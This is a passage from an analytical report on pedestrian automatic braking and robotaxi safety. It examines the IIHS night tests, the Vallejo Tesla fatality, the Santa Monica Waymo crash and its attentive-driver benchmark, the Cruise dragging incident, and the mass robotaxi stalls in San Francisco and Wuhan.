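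A study by IIHS researchers shows how much clothing can matter. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. An adult-sized dummy crossed the track at night as each car approached at 25 mph (40 km/h), well within the speed range of both sets of standard tests. The researchers dressed the dummy in black, in white, in a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips placed like those on a roadworker's clothing. According to Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi-vis clothing, IIHS says*, they also tested with no light at the crosswalk, with 10 lux and with 20 lux, the level the US government recommends.

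Two of the three cars hit the dummy in most runs. Planetizen's *Study* (2025) reports that the Honda and the Mazda both hit it when it wore reflective strips, and that the Honda also hit it in the reflective jacket. The Subaru stopped for most of the dummies. Clothing that makes a person easier for human drivers to see can evidently make that person harder for some AEB systems to recognise. This may be because bright strips break up the human outline on which a camera's software depends, but the researchers did not examine the software.

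Three models are too few to represent all cars, and the Subaru's result shows that the problem is not inherent in AEB. Still, the study is a good example of how testing can reveal an omission. The dummy's speed, size and path were ordinary, and nobody writing a specification would deliberately exclude a person in reflective clothing. In the terms used earlier, the failure looks more like an implementation fault than a specification gap, because a requirement to stop for "an adult pedestrian" already covers the roadworker. But a manufacturer that tests only with an ordinarily dressed dummy won't find out whether its car meets that requirement.

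Crash records point to a wider problem with darkness. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports that AEB with pedestrian detection reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads, where it is badly needed because most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. IIHS has since given night-time performance more weight in its ratings, and manufacturers are working on the problem.

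Older systems also did worse with children. The American motoring organisation AAA tested four cars at 20 mph for *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019). The cars avoided an adult dummy crossing the road in 40% of runs and a child dummy in 11%. These results are too old to describe current cars, but they show why a single pass mark for "pedestrians" would hide large differences in how well cars avoid different people.

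Both sets of tests now include children. Euro NCAP's frontal protocol has no dummy in a wheelchair and none lying in the road. Someone lying down is low and still, and does not look like the upright figures a detector may have been trained on. They may be there because another vehicle has already hit them.

### Vallejo, October 2026

At about 2:35 a.m. on Thursday 22 October 2026, a Tesla struck a 71-year-old man who was crossing Interstate 80 on foot in Vallejo, California. He died at the scene. The 26-year-old driver told the police that the car was driving itself using a driver-assistance system that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving.

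The California Highway Patrol reviewed video from the Tesla's dashboard camera. According to its preliminary account, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway*, the man walked from the right shoulder of the freeway towards the central divide, into the path of the Tesla, which was travelling at about 70 mph. The car braked and veered left, but its right front hit him. A second vehicle then appears to have hit him as he lay in the road, and its driver did not stop.

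The Tesla was travelling at about 70 mph, almost twice the top speed in Euro NCAP's braking tests for pedestrians (37 mph) and 20 mph above the top speed in its warning tests. On a dry road, a car needs roughly 75 metres to brake to a stop from 70 mph, about 3.5 times the 21 metres it needs from 37 mph. The US rule, FMVSS 127, requires automatic braking for pedestrians only up to 45 mph, so even a car that complied with it would not have had to brake in this case. Freeways are generally closed to pedestrians, but some people walk on them anyway, and the 45 mph limit leaves out most of them.

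It is not clear whether any driver or system could have avoided him. If he walked at 5 km/h across one 12-foot (3.7-metre) lane before reaching the Tesla's, he would have been on the roadway for about 2.6 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels 82 metres. Braking from that speed takes 75 metres, so the car could have stopped in time only if the brakes had come on within about a quarter of a second. If he had crossed two lanes first, the driver or system would have had nearly three seconds to react, but only if the driver or the car's cameras could detect him in the dark from about 165 metres away.

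As of 22 October, the police were still investigating and had not identified the driver of the second vehicle. The driver's statement is the only published evidence that the system was engaged. The police account of the video does not establish whether the system or the driver braked and steered, how early the braking began, or how fast the car was going when it hit the man. Investigators could answer some of these questions from the car's records. If the system was driving and began to brake late, they would still have to find out whether it failed to detect him, or detected him but did not predict that he would keep walking.

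## Santa Monica, 2026: a child from behind a parked car, and the comparison with a human driver

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl as she hurried across 24th Street in Santa Monica, California, near an elementary school. She had minor injuries. Waymo stated in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Like the track tests of automatic braking, this comparison starts from a fixed approach speed. US investigators want to know whether 17 mph was cautious enough.

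### What happened on 24th Street

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which is still preliminary. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was empty. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north, past a queue of five vehicles waiting at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle, went to its front and crossed quickly behind the next one, a Chevrolet Suburban. The Suburban, a tall SUV, hid her from the Waymo until she came out from behind it.

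The Waymo braked but hit her near its front right headlight, then stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road.

Early reports, including the document that opened the federal defect investigation, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), described the SUV as double-parked. The NTSB, which had video from the Waymo car and from a school surveillance camera, places the SUV in the drop-off queue. This makes the girl's appearance easier to anticipate, because children are likely to get out of cars queuing beside a school. However, she was crossing where drivers might not expect it. According to the police account in Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), she entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from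 the crossing guard on duty.

### What the investigators are asking

NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. It is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It is also examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, whether they obey the speed limits there, and how Waymo responded after the impact. The NTSB's separate investigation was still open in September 2026 and had not determined a probable cause.

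NHTSA is asking about the car's intended behaviour, which is part of its specification. If Waymo required its cars to pass a queue like this at 10 mph, for example, then a car doing 17 mph had an implementation fault. If Waymo allowed 17 mph, the crash may have exposed a specification gap. In its statement, Waymo does not mention any requirement to slow down near a school or where the view is blocked.

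The posted limits don't settle whether the car was cautious enough. Before it braked, the car was travelling 8 mph below the 25 mph limit of the school zone where the crash happened. But the impact was only about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone, which the car had left about two seconds earlier. The NTSB has not said how fast the car was going in the slower zone.

### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

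Waymo attributes the 14 mph figure to its "peer-reviewed model". Its statement gives no distances, response times or braking rates for the crash, so outsiders cannot check the calculation. Peer review of the model also doesn't show that Waymo applied it correctly to this crash.

The model is a reference driver that Waymo calls NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), who is sober, awake and never looks away from the danger. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, acknowledge that no such person exists, because all drivers take their eyes off the road at times. NIEON is therefore a more demanding benchmark for reacting to a hazard than an average driver would be.

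The timing of its response comes from *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2022), by Waymo researchers Engström, Liu and colleagues. Older methods gave drivers a fixed response time, such as 1.25 seconds for an unexpected event. But across four simulator studies the paper compares, drivers' average response time to a braking car ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds, largely because the danger developed faster in some studies than in others. It can also be unclear when to start timing, for example if another car approaches a junction at a steady speed and then fails to give way.

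Their model deals with both problems by starting from what the driver expects:

1. An analyst writes down the driver's expectation, such as that the car ahead will keep going.
2. The analyst marks T1, the first moment when something visible contradicts the expectation.
3. The analyst marks T2, the moment when the evidence is strong enough to leave no doubt. For a car ahead, this is when its image in the driver's eye is widening at 0.05 radians per second.
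4. The time between T1 and T2 is the ramp-up time. The response time in seconds, counted from T1, is 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time.
5. A separate part of the model then simulates braking alone, a swerve to the left and a swerve to the right. NIEON gets whichever result is best, although a real driver would have to choose without knowing the results.

For a child who comes into view all at once, the ramp-up time is zero and the response time is 0.63 seconds. If she comes into view over half a second, the response time is about 0.87 seconds.

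Waymo's two impact speeds are plausible on this model. Suppose the human and the Waymo both brake at 7 metres per second squared, and the human responds after 0.63 seconds. The human would hit the girl at 14 mph if she came into view about 6.1 metres ahead. From that distance, the Waymo would hit her at 6 mph if it started braking after about 0.33 seconds. Braking 0.3 seconds earlier would therefore explain the whole difference in impact speed.

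The evidence behind the model is much thinner for a child running into the road than for a car braking ahead. Engström and colleagues fitted the formula to 36 crashes and near-crashes in which a driver closed in on a vehicle ahead, and none involved a pedestrian. In those cases, ramp-up time explained only about 30% of the variation in response times, while the formula explained 62% of the variation in the averages from the four simulator studies. Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo gives NIEON a faster response for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles, which makes the benchmark stricter, but they do not publish the value.

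Researchers also know less about how people brake and swerve than about when they start. In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) note that experiments have mostly measured response timing, and they used a driving simulator to study the manoeuvres themselves. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* notes a lack of models that capture the choice, timing and execution of a response together across different situations.

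### How Waymo tests collision avoidance

Waymo also uses NIEON as the pass mark in its collision avoidance testing. The tests cover the "responder role", Waymo's term for situations in which someone else does something surprising and the car has to brake or swerve urgently. Kusano and colleagues describe the programme as it stood in 2022.

Waymo's engineers list combinations of road users, road layouts, manoeuvres and complications such as blocked views and low sun. They leave out combinations that cannot occur in the operational design domain or cannot lead to a conflict. They then check the list against crash databases, recordings of ordinary people driving, and data from Waymo's own test vehicles. For most of the scenarios, staff record sensor data on a test track, and the engineers replay it to the driving software in simulation. They can also change the other road users' speeds and positions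 to make a scenario harder. To check the simulator, they repeat about 70 scenarios on a real track with dummy pedestrians and cyclists.

When Waymo prepared to operate in San Francisco and central Phoenix, its vehicles recorded eight to nine times as many pedestrians there as in the Phoenix suburbs. Its existing test scenarios included pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles, but few involved double-parked ones. Engineers added more of these, including a person jumping from the back of a double-parked delivery truck. Waymo had therefore been testing situations much like the Santa Monica crash for more than three years before it happened.

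The engineers sort the scenarios into "safety groups" by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. To pass, the ADS must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON in each safety group and in two broader groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. A collision with a child counts as a serious-injury event if the predicted chance of a serious injury is at least 1.5%, compared with 10% for other pedestrians.

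In the 2022 evaluation for San Francisco and Phoenix, the ADS met these criteria in more than 13,000 scenarios across 35 safety groups. Kusano and colleagues do not give the collision counts, so readers cannot tell how often the ADS hit someone or how much it outperformed NIEON.

The pass mark does not require the car to avoid the child. If Waymo's figures for Santa Monica are right, a simulation of the crash would count as one collision each for the ADS and NIEON, with the ADS hitting her more gently. This result would not count against the ADS, because it would have done at least as well as NIEON. The crash therefore shows that a car can meet the pass mark and still hit a child whom a slower car might have avoided, not that Waymo's tests missed a situation.

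The same paper has evidence on how much such a list misses. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when test drivers had taken over on public roads. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them (25%). Nearly half of these omissions involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo found the omissions before it removed the test drivers, which is a point in favour of its process, but it had to drive on public roads to do so.

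Another Waymo study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), compared the ADS with NIEON in 16 simulated conflicts based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The ADS prevented 12 of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. SAE published these results in April 2026, but Waymo first released them in 2022, so they do not describe its current software. With only 16 cases, a lead of two collisions is weak evidence that the ADS is better at avoiding them.

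### The speed before the child appeared

Scanlon and colleagues distinguish avoiding a conflict from avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun. Their study measures only the second, and Waymo's claim about Santa Monica is also only about the second. Waymo's comparison leaves out any benefit from slowing down beforehand, because it puts the human "in this same situation", which presumably means approaching at 17 mph.

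Even a slightly lower speed could have been enough. When a car brakes at a constant rate, the square of its speed falls by the same amount over each metre. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so between the point where it began braking and the point of impact it lost 17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253. A car that started braking at the same point and at the same rate would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been travelling at

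√253 ≈ 15.9 mph,

which is only about 1 mph slower.

Using the earlier assumptions, in which the girl comes into view 6.1 metres ahead and each driver brakes at 7 metres per second squared, reaction time and approach speed can be compared directly:

| Driver | Approach speed (mph) | Response time (seconds) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 17 | 0.33 | Hits her at 6 mph |
| Attentive human | 17 | 0.63 | Hits her at 14 mph |
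| Waymo | 15 | 0.33 | Stops about 0.7 metres short |
| Attentive human | 15 | 0.63 | Hits her at about 10 mph |
| Attentive human | 13 | 0.63 | Stops just short |

On these figures, a human driver who approached 4 mph slower than the Waymo would have done better, despite taking almost twice as long to respond.

These sums leave out several things:

- A slower car covers less ground before it starts braking. The 15.9 mph calculation ignores this because it fixes the braking point, so the car could have been going slightly faster and still stopped. With the response time in the table, the limit is about 16.2 mph.
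- The girl was moving. She came from the car's left and it hit her with its front right, so she had already crossed most of its width. If the car had arrived a few tenths of a second later, it might have missed her without stopping.
- A car that had been going more slowly for some time would have been further back when she ran out.
- Brakes take time to reach full force, and Waymo's speeds are approximate.

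The calculations also rely on knowing afterwards where the girl ran out. If she had run out 3 metres ahead of the car, it would have needed to be going at about 10 mph to stop in time, with the same response time and braking. A specification has to set the speed before anyone knows where a child will appear, so it needs a behavioural assumption, which the arithmetic cannot supply, about how close to a moving car a child might run out.

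### Should the car have been going more slowly?

The case for slowing down rests on what was known before the girl appeared. The car had just dropped someone off outside the school, it was drop-off time, and the car could not see behind the queue of vehicles it was passing. HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe* describes the regulators' question as whether 17 mph was responsible "regardless of the posted limit". Slowing down for a short stretch causes little delay. Over 100 metres, driving at 15 mph instead of 17 mph adds less than two seconds, and driving at 10 mph adds about nine.

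Some critics want Waymo to stay away from schools at these times. Education Week (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop operating in the mornings and afternoons of school days, after its cars kept passing school buses illegally despite a recall. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reports that some critics in Santa Monica called for Waymo's service to be suspended, while local advocates defended the company.

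Waymo says the crash shows its system's safety benefit, because the car hit the girl much more gently than a human driver would have. This is a good argument about reaction time. A sudden ban near schools could also make children less safe if human drivers, who react more slowly, replaced the robotaxis. But neither point justifies a robotaxi passing the queue at 17 mph if it could pass at 12 mph.

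The company also relies on its overall record. Before the Santa Monica crash, Waymo claimed five times fewer injury crashes than human drivers and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, in a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. Unlike the comparison with NIEON, crash rates reflect approach speed, since a fleet that regularly drove too fast past blocked views would hit more people. However, an average over all of Waymo's driving could hide a problem on school streets at 8:30 in the morning.

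Philip Koopman, a researcher in autonomous-vehicle safety, considers Waymo's statistical claims overstated and thinks it will take years to establish how safe robotaxis are overall. Until then, he expects people to compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time, particularly when a robotaxi endangers schoolchildren. He made these remarks about robotaxis in general and did not discuss the Santa Monica crash.

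A fair comparison for this incident would also let the human driver choose the approach speed, as the "competent and careful" driver in some approval rules would have to. Investigators could measure how fast careful drivers pass the queue on 24th Street at drop-off time. Waymo's comparison is reasonable if most of them drive at 17 mph or more, but if they slow to 12 mph, many would have stopped for the girl.

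## San Francisco, October 2023: a car that stopped and then moved again

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped with her underneath it, then set off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. The robotaxi did further harm in the seconds after the collision, a period that Waymo's comparison for Santa Monica does not cover.

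The most detailed account comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Its analysis is an appendix to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law, notes that the analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the timelines from both documents and advises readers to assume that they show Cruise in the best possible light.

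### From the green light to the final stop

The empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light with a Nissan in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, a pedestrian started across the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking first, and later fled. The police cited both the driver and the pedestrian for breaking traffic law and considered the driver most at fault.

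In this timeline, zero is the moment when the Cruise car hit her:

| Seconds | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −1.17 | 17.9 | She comes off the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is 6.55 metres from the point of impact |
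| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands the car to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The Cruise car hits her, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | The car starts moving again and reaches up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good |

### Could the car have avoided the first impact?

Exponent calculated that the Cruise car would have stopped in time if its software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. The pedestrian landed in the car's lane at that moment, so a car that responded only to her landing would have had to request braking instantly. The software took about half a second to react.

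Exponent also concluded that the car might have hit her even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the last moment when the software could have requested full braking and stopped the car in time.

According to Exponent, a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It assumed that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. The Cruise car reached her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. By Exponent's stopping calculation, a driver had to start braking within about 2.1 seconds of the Nissan hitting her, which only the quickest drivers in its range would have managed. This limit is later than 2.9 seconds minus the braking time, because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance.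 Some drivers might not have noticed the collision at all, because of glare or because a windscreen pillar blocked their view.

These calculations start when the Nissan hit her, but the Cruise car had earlier reasons to slow down. Its software had been tracking her for more than half a minute. The car accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she crossed its lane, because the software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman considers this a possible breach of California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else is needed to keep them safe.

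At 4.8 seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The software checked whether either path conflicted with the Cruise car's route, but not whether the Nissan might hit the pedestrian.

A small difference in speed would again have mattered. If the car had stayed at 15 mph after she stopped in the next lane, it would have been about 10 metres from the point of impact when she landed, based on the reported speeds. It would then have stopped about a metre short of that point, even if the software had taken the same half-second to request braking.

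A requirement to slow down beside anyone stranded in the next lane would have covered this situation, even if the designers had not foreseen that the Nissan would hit the pedestrian and throw her into the Cruise car's lane. Cruise employees argued that nobody could reasonably have expected that sequence, and one called it an "insane hypothetical". The requirement would also have covered another possibility Koopman points out, that she might have noticed the Nissan coming and run back across the Cruise car's lane. The lack of such a requirement was a specification gap, although the software's difficulty in tracking her after the Nissan hit her was closer to an implementation fault.

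### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software decided whether the car should stay where it was or pull over. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the decision depended on who or what was involved, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. After a more serious collision, the car made an emergency stop and stayed there. After a less serious one, it pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state described earlier.

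Cruise wanted its cars to pull over because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash and delay other people. Koopman suggests that public criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking streets may also have influenced the design.

In San Francisco, the software chose to pull over after a series of errors:

1. The Nissan carried the pedestrian on its bonnet and then its roof. Within a second of that collision, the Cruise car's software was tracking her only intermittently.
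2. The software last labelled her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. It braked because it detected that something was occupying the road ahead.
3. By then she was lying face down, so close to the car that its lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane.
4. The software used its latest tracking data to work out where the impact had occurred. The data wrongly placed her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact.
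5. It treated the side impact as less serious than a frontal one and chose to pull over.
6. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the rule allowed it to stay. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the position and moved the car forward.

The unstable label mattered less after the collision than it had in Tempe, because Cruise's collision software treated an object as a vulnerable road user, the category that includes pedestrians, unless it had identified the object as a motor vehicle or other large object. The error about the pedestrian's location was more important.

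A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time she was under the car. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped only because her body resisted its movement and the wheels turned at different speeds, which the software registered as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres) while looking for a place to stop.

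### Was the second movement a specification gap?

The car's moving again could be called an implementation fault, because Cruise already had a rule for keeping the car stopped after a serious collision. The software would have followed that rule if it had recorded a frontal impact.

But Cruise's rules also allowed the car to move when the software had lost track of someone it might have hit. Sensors work poorly very close to a car and underneath it, and maps contain mistakes, so the designers could have expected the software to be wrong about a person's position sometimes. They needed a requirement to establish where the person was before the car moved, and the errors in tracking and mapping revealed that it was missing. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash, which also suggests that the problem was in the design.

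Cruise's car compares much less favourably with a human driver here than it does for the first impact. According to Exponent, an alert driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what.

Cruise also had remote assistance workers in Arizona who could have checked the scene. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over, having waited only about a twentieth of a second before moving. One of the workers later described seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet. Their video was slightly delayed, and they would have needed time to understand it, but even a short wait would have given them a chance to keep the car stopped.

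### Tests that end too early

Neither the track tests of automatic braking nor Waymo's pass mark for collision avoidance covers what a car does after it has hit someone and stopped.

If a laboratory had recreated the San Francisco crash and ended the test when the car stopped, its engineers would have recorded late braking, an impact at 18.6 mph and a stationary car 1.78 seconds later. They might then have improved the tracking and braking, but repeating the test would never have shown them that the car was about to move again.

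To find the second failure, engineers would have had to leave the software running and the dummy where it fell. In San Francisco, seven seconds passed between the first stop and the final one, so the test would have had to continue for at least that long. Any movement of the car would count as a failure. Engineers could repeat the test with the dummy in front of the car, beside it and underneath it, and with deliberate errors in the tracking data and the map. They would also need to test some collisions after which the car should pull over, because otherwise a car that never moved after a collision would pass every test.

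Cruise was unlikely to find the problem by driving more. It later estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles before the crash. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance is about 5% to 39%.

Cruise based its estimate on a review of about three weeks, which used past driving data and extensive simulations. Its engineers could probably have found the failure in simulation before the crash if they had tested what the car did after running someone over.

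### The recall, and when a car should move

On 3 October, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether the company should stop its fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars in the state. Cruise paused its driverless cars two days later.

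In November, Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary in the San Francisco incident. The recall filing does not describe the new rule, so it is unclear whether Cruise now required a car to locate a person before moving or only improved its ability to distinguish frontal from side impacts.

The recall dealt only with behaviour after a collision. NHTSA separately investigated whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It had received two crash reports involving pedestrians and found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

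The California regulators also accused Cruise of failing to tell them promptly about the dragging. In January 2024 the company offered to pay $75,000 to settle one of those cases. By then its chief executive had resigned and the company had dismissed nine other executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

Koopman recommends that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who may be underneath it. He thinks a brief wait for remote assistance is justified even if the car blocks traffic. In a follow-up article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he again suggests waiting for remote confirmation after a crash with a pedestrian. He also wants remote staff to call the emergency services immediately if anyone might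 be hurt, a call that a bystander made in San Francisco. These are one researcher's recommendations and do not bind manufacturers.

Waiting is also risky, because another vehicle might hit a car that stays in a fast lane after a minor scrape. A sensible rule could let the car pull over if it has clearly hit only another vehicle, and require it to wait if it might have hit a person. Designers would also have to decide what the car should do if it cannot reach remote assistance.

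## Robotaxis that stop in the road: power cuts, outages and emergency scenes

Cruise's robotaxi made a woman's injuries worse by moving when it should have waited, but a stationary car can also cause harm if another vehicle runs into it or it blocks an ambulance. Designers nevertheless often treat stopping as the safe choice when the software is unsure what to do. The risk grows when many cars stop together, as they did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 and a system failure in Wuhan, China, in March 2026.

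### Dark signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns crossing. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote assistance worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

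Waymo (2026) gave a timeline of the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume, and the staff took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and tried to park its cars or return them to depots. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

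Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. The figure counts stops, and one car can stop several times, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times.

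Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It also says that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help.

### Why remote confirmation failed

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED. But the county transport authority's summary, SFCTA (2026), lists the ratio of operators to cars among the details Waymo declined to disclose.

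However many staff there are, a queue grows once requests arrive faster than they can answer them. Suppose 40 workers each need a minute per request. If cars send 30 requests a minute, few cars wait long. If they send 50, the queue grows by 10 a minute, and after 20 minutes 200 cars are waiting. The last of them will wait five minutes for an answer, although demand is only 25% more than the staff can handle.

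Cars normally need help at different times and with unrelated problems, but the power cut gave hundreds of them the same problem on the same evening. Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to release particular cars first. He speculates that poor handling of the queue may have caused longer delays than the staff shortage alone would have.

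Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That is largely right, because the waiting cars were following their rule. But the rule depended on Waymo's staff answering promptly, and a car that received no answer kept waiting at the junction. The specification needed an "otherwise" clause for this case, such as a time limit after which the car would look for somewhere to park. This gap had nothing to do with road users breaking the rules.

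A test with one car, one dark signal and an attentive remote worker would not have exposed this gap, and neither did the smaller outages. To find it, engineers would have had to simulate hundreds of cars sharing a limited number of remote workers. Power cuts were foreseeable enough to justify the effort. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that "California loses power all the time". In the same article, Koopman recommended mock disaster drills with city officials.

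Smith also questions whether pausing in traffic should count as reaching a minimal risk condition. Under SAE's classification, a level 4 system must reach that condition without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith says a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3. He wants SAE to add a "floor" to its definition, a minimum standard that the stop must meet.

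### What the stopped cars blocked

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) reports that agency staff identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

Fire department records show three cases of interference with emergency services:

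- At about 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the substation fire that had caused the power cut found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and had to move it to let other units in.
- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- At about 5:40 p.m., a Waymo car blocked a unit on its way to another fire. The city had already sent operators two messages telling them to avoid the area.

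Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Most of the 42 incidents occurred between 6 and 8 p.m. Waymo had already suspended its service by then, but refusing new passengers does not clear stationary cars from the streets.

These records are incomplete because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. SFMTA also accepts that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while the city's records show at least four incidents in which they moved one.

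Waymo had some warning of problems with its hotline. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times, for 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### Waymo's changes

Waymo now has an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, so that managers can act sooner. The company can also mark a region as having a power cut, which lets cars there cross dark junctions with fewer confirmation checks. At the March hearing, its representatives said they had improved staffing for major incidents, but they did not say by how many people. They would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into the cars' software.

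These changes should help in another power cut, but they would help less in an emergency that also disabled the mobile networks, because cars that still needed help could not request it. San Francisco officials are particularly worried that stationary cars could block evacuation routes in a major earthquake.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. Police began receiving reports of stationary cars at about 8:57 p.m. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) describes cars stopped on major roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports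 that a traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out in heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours.

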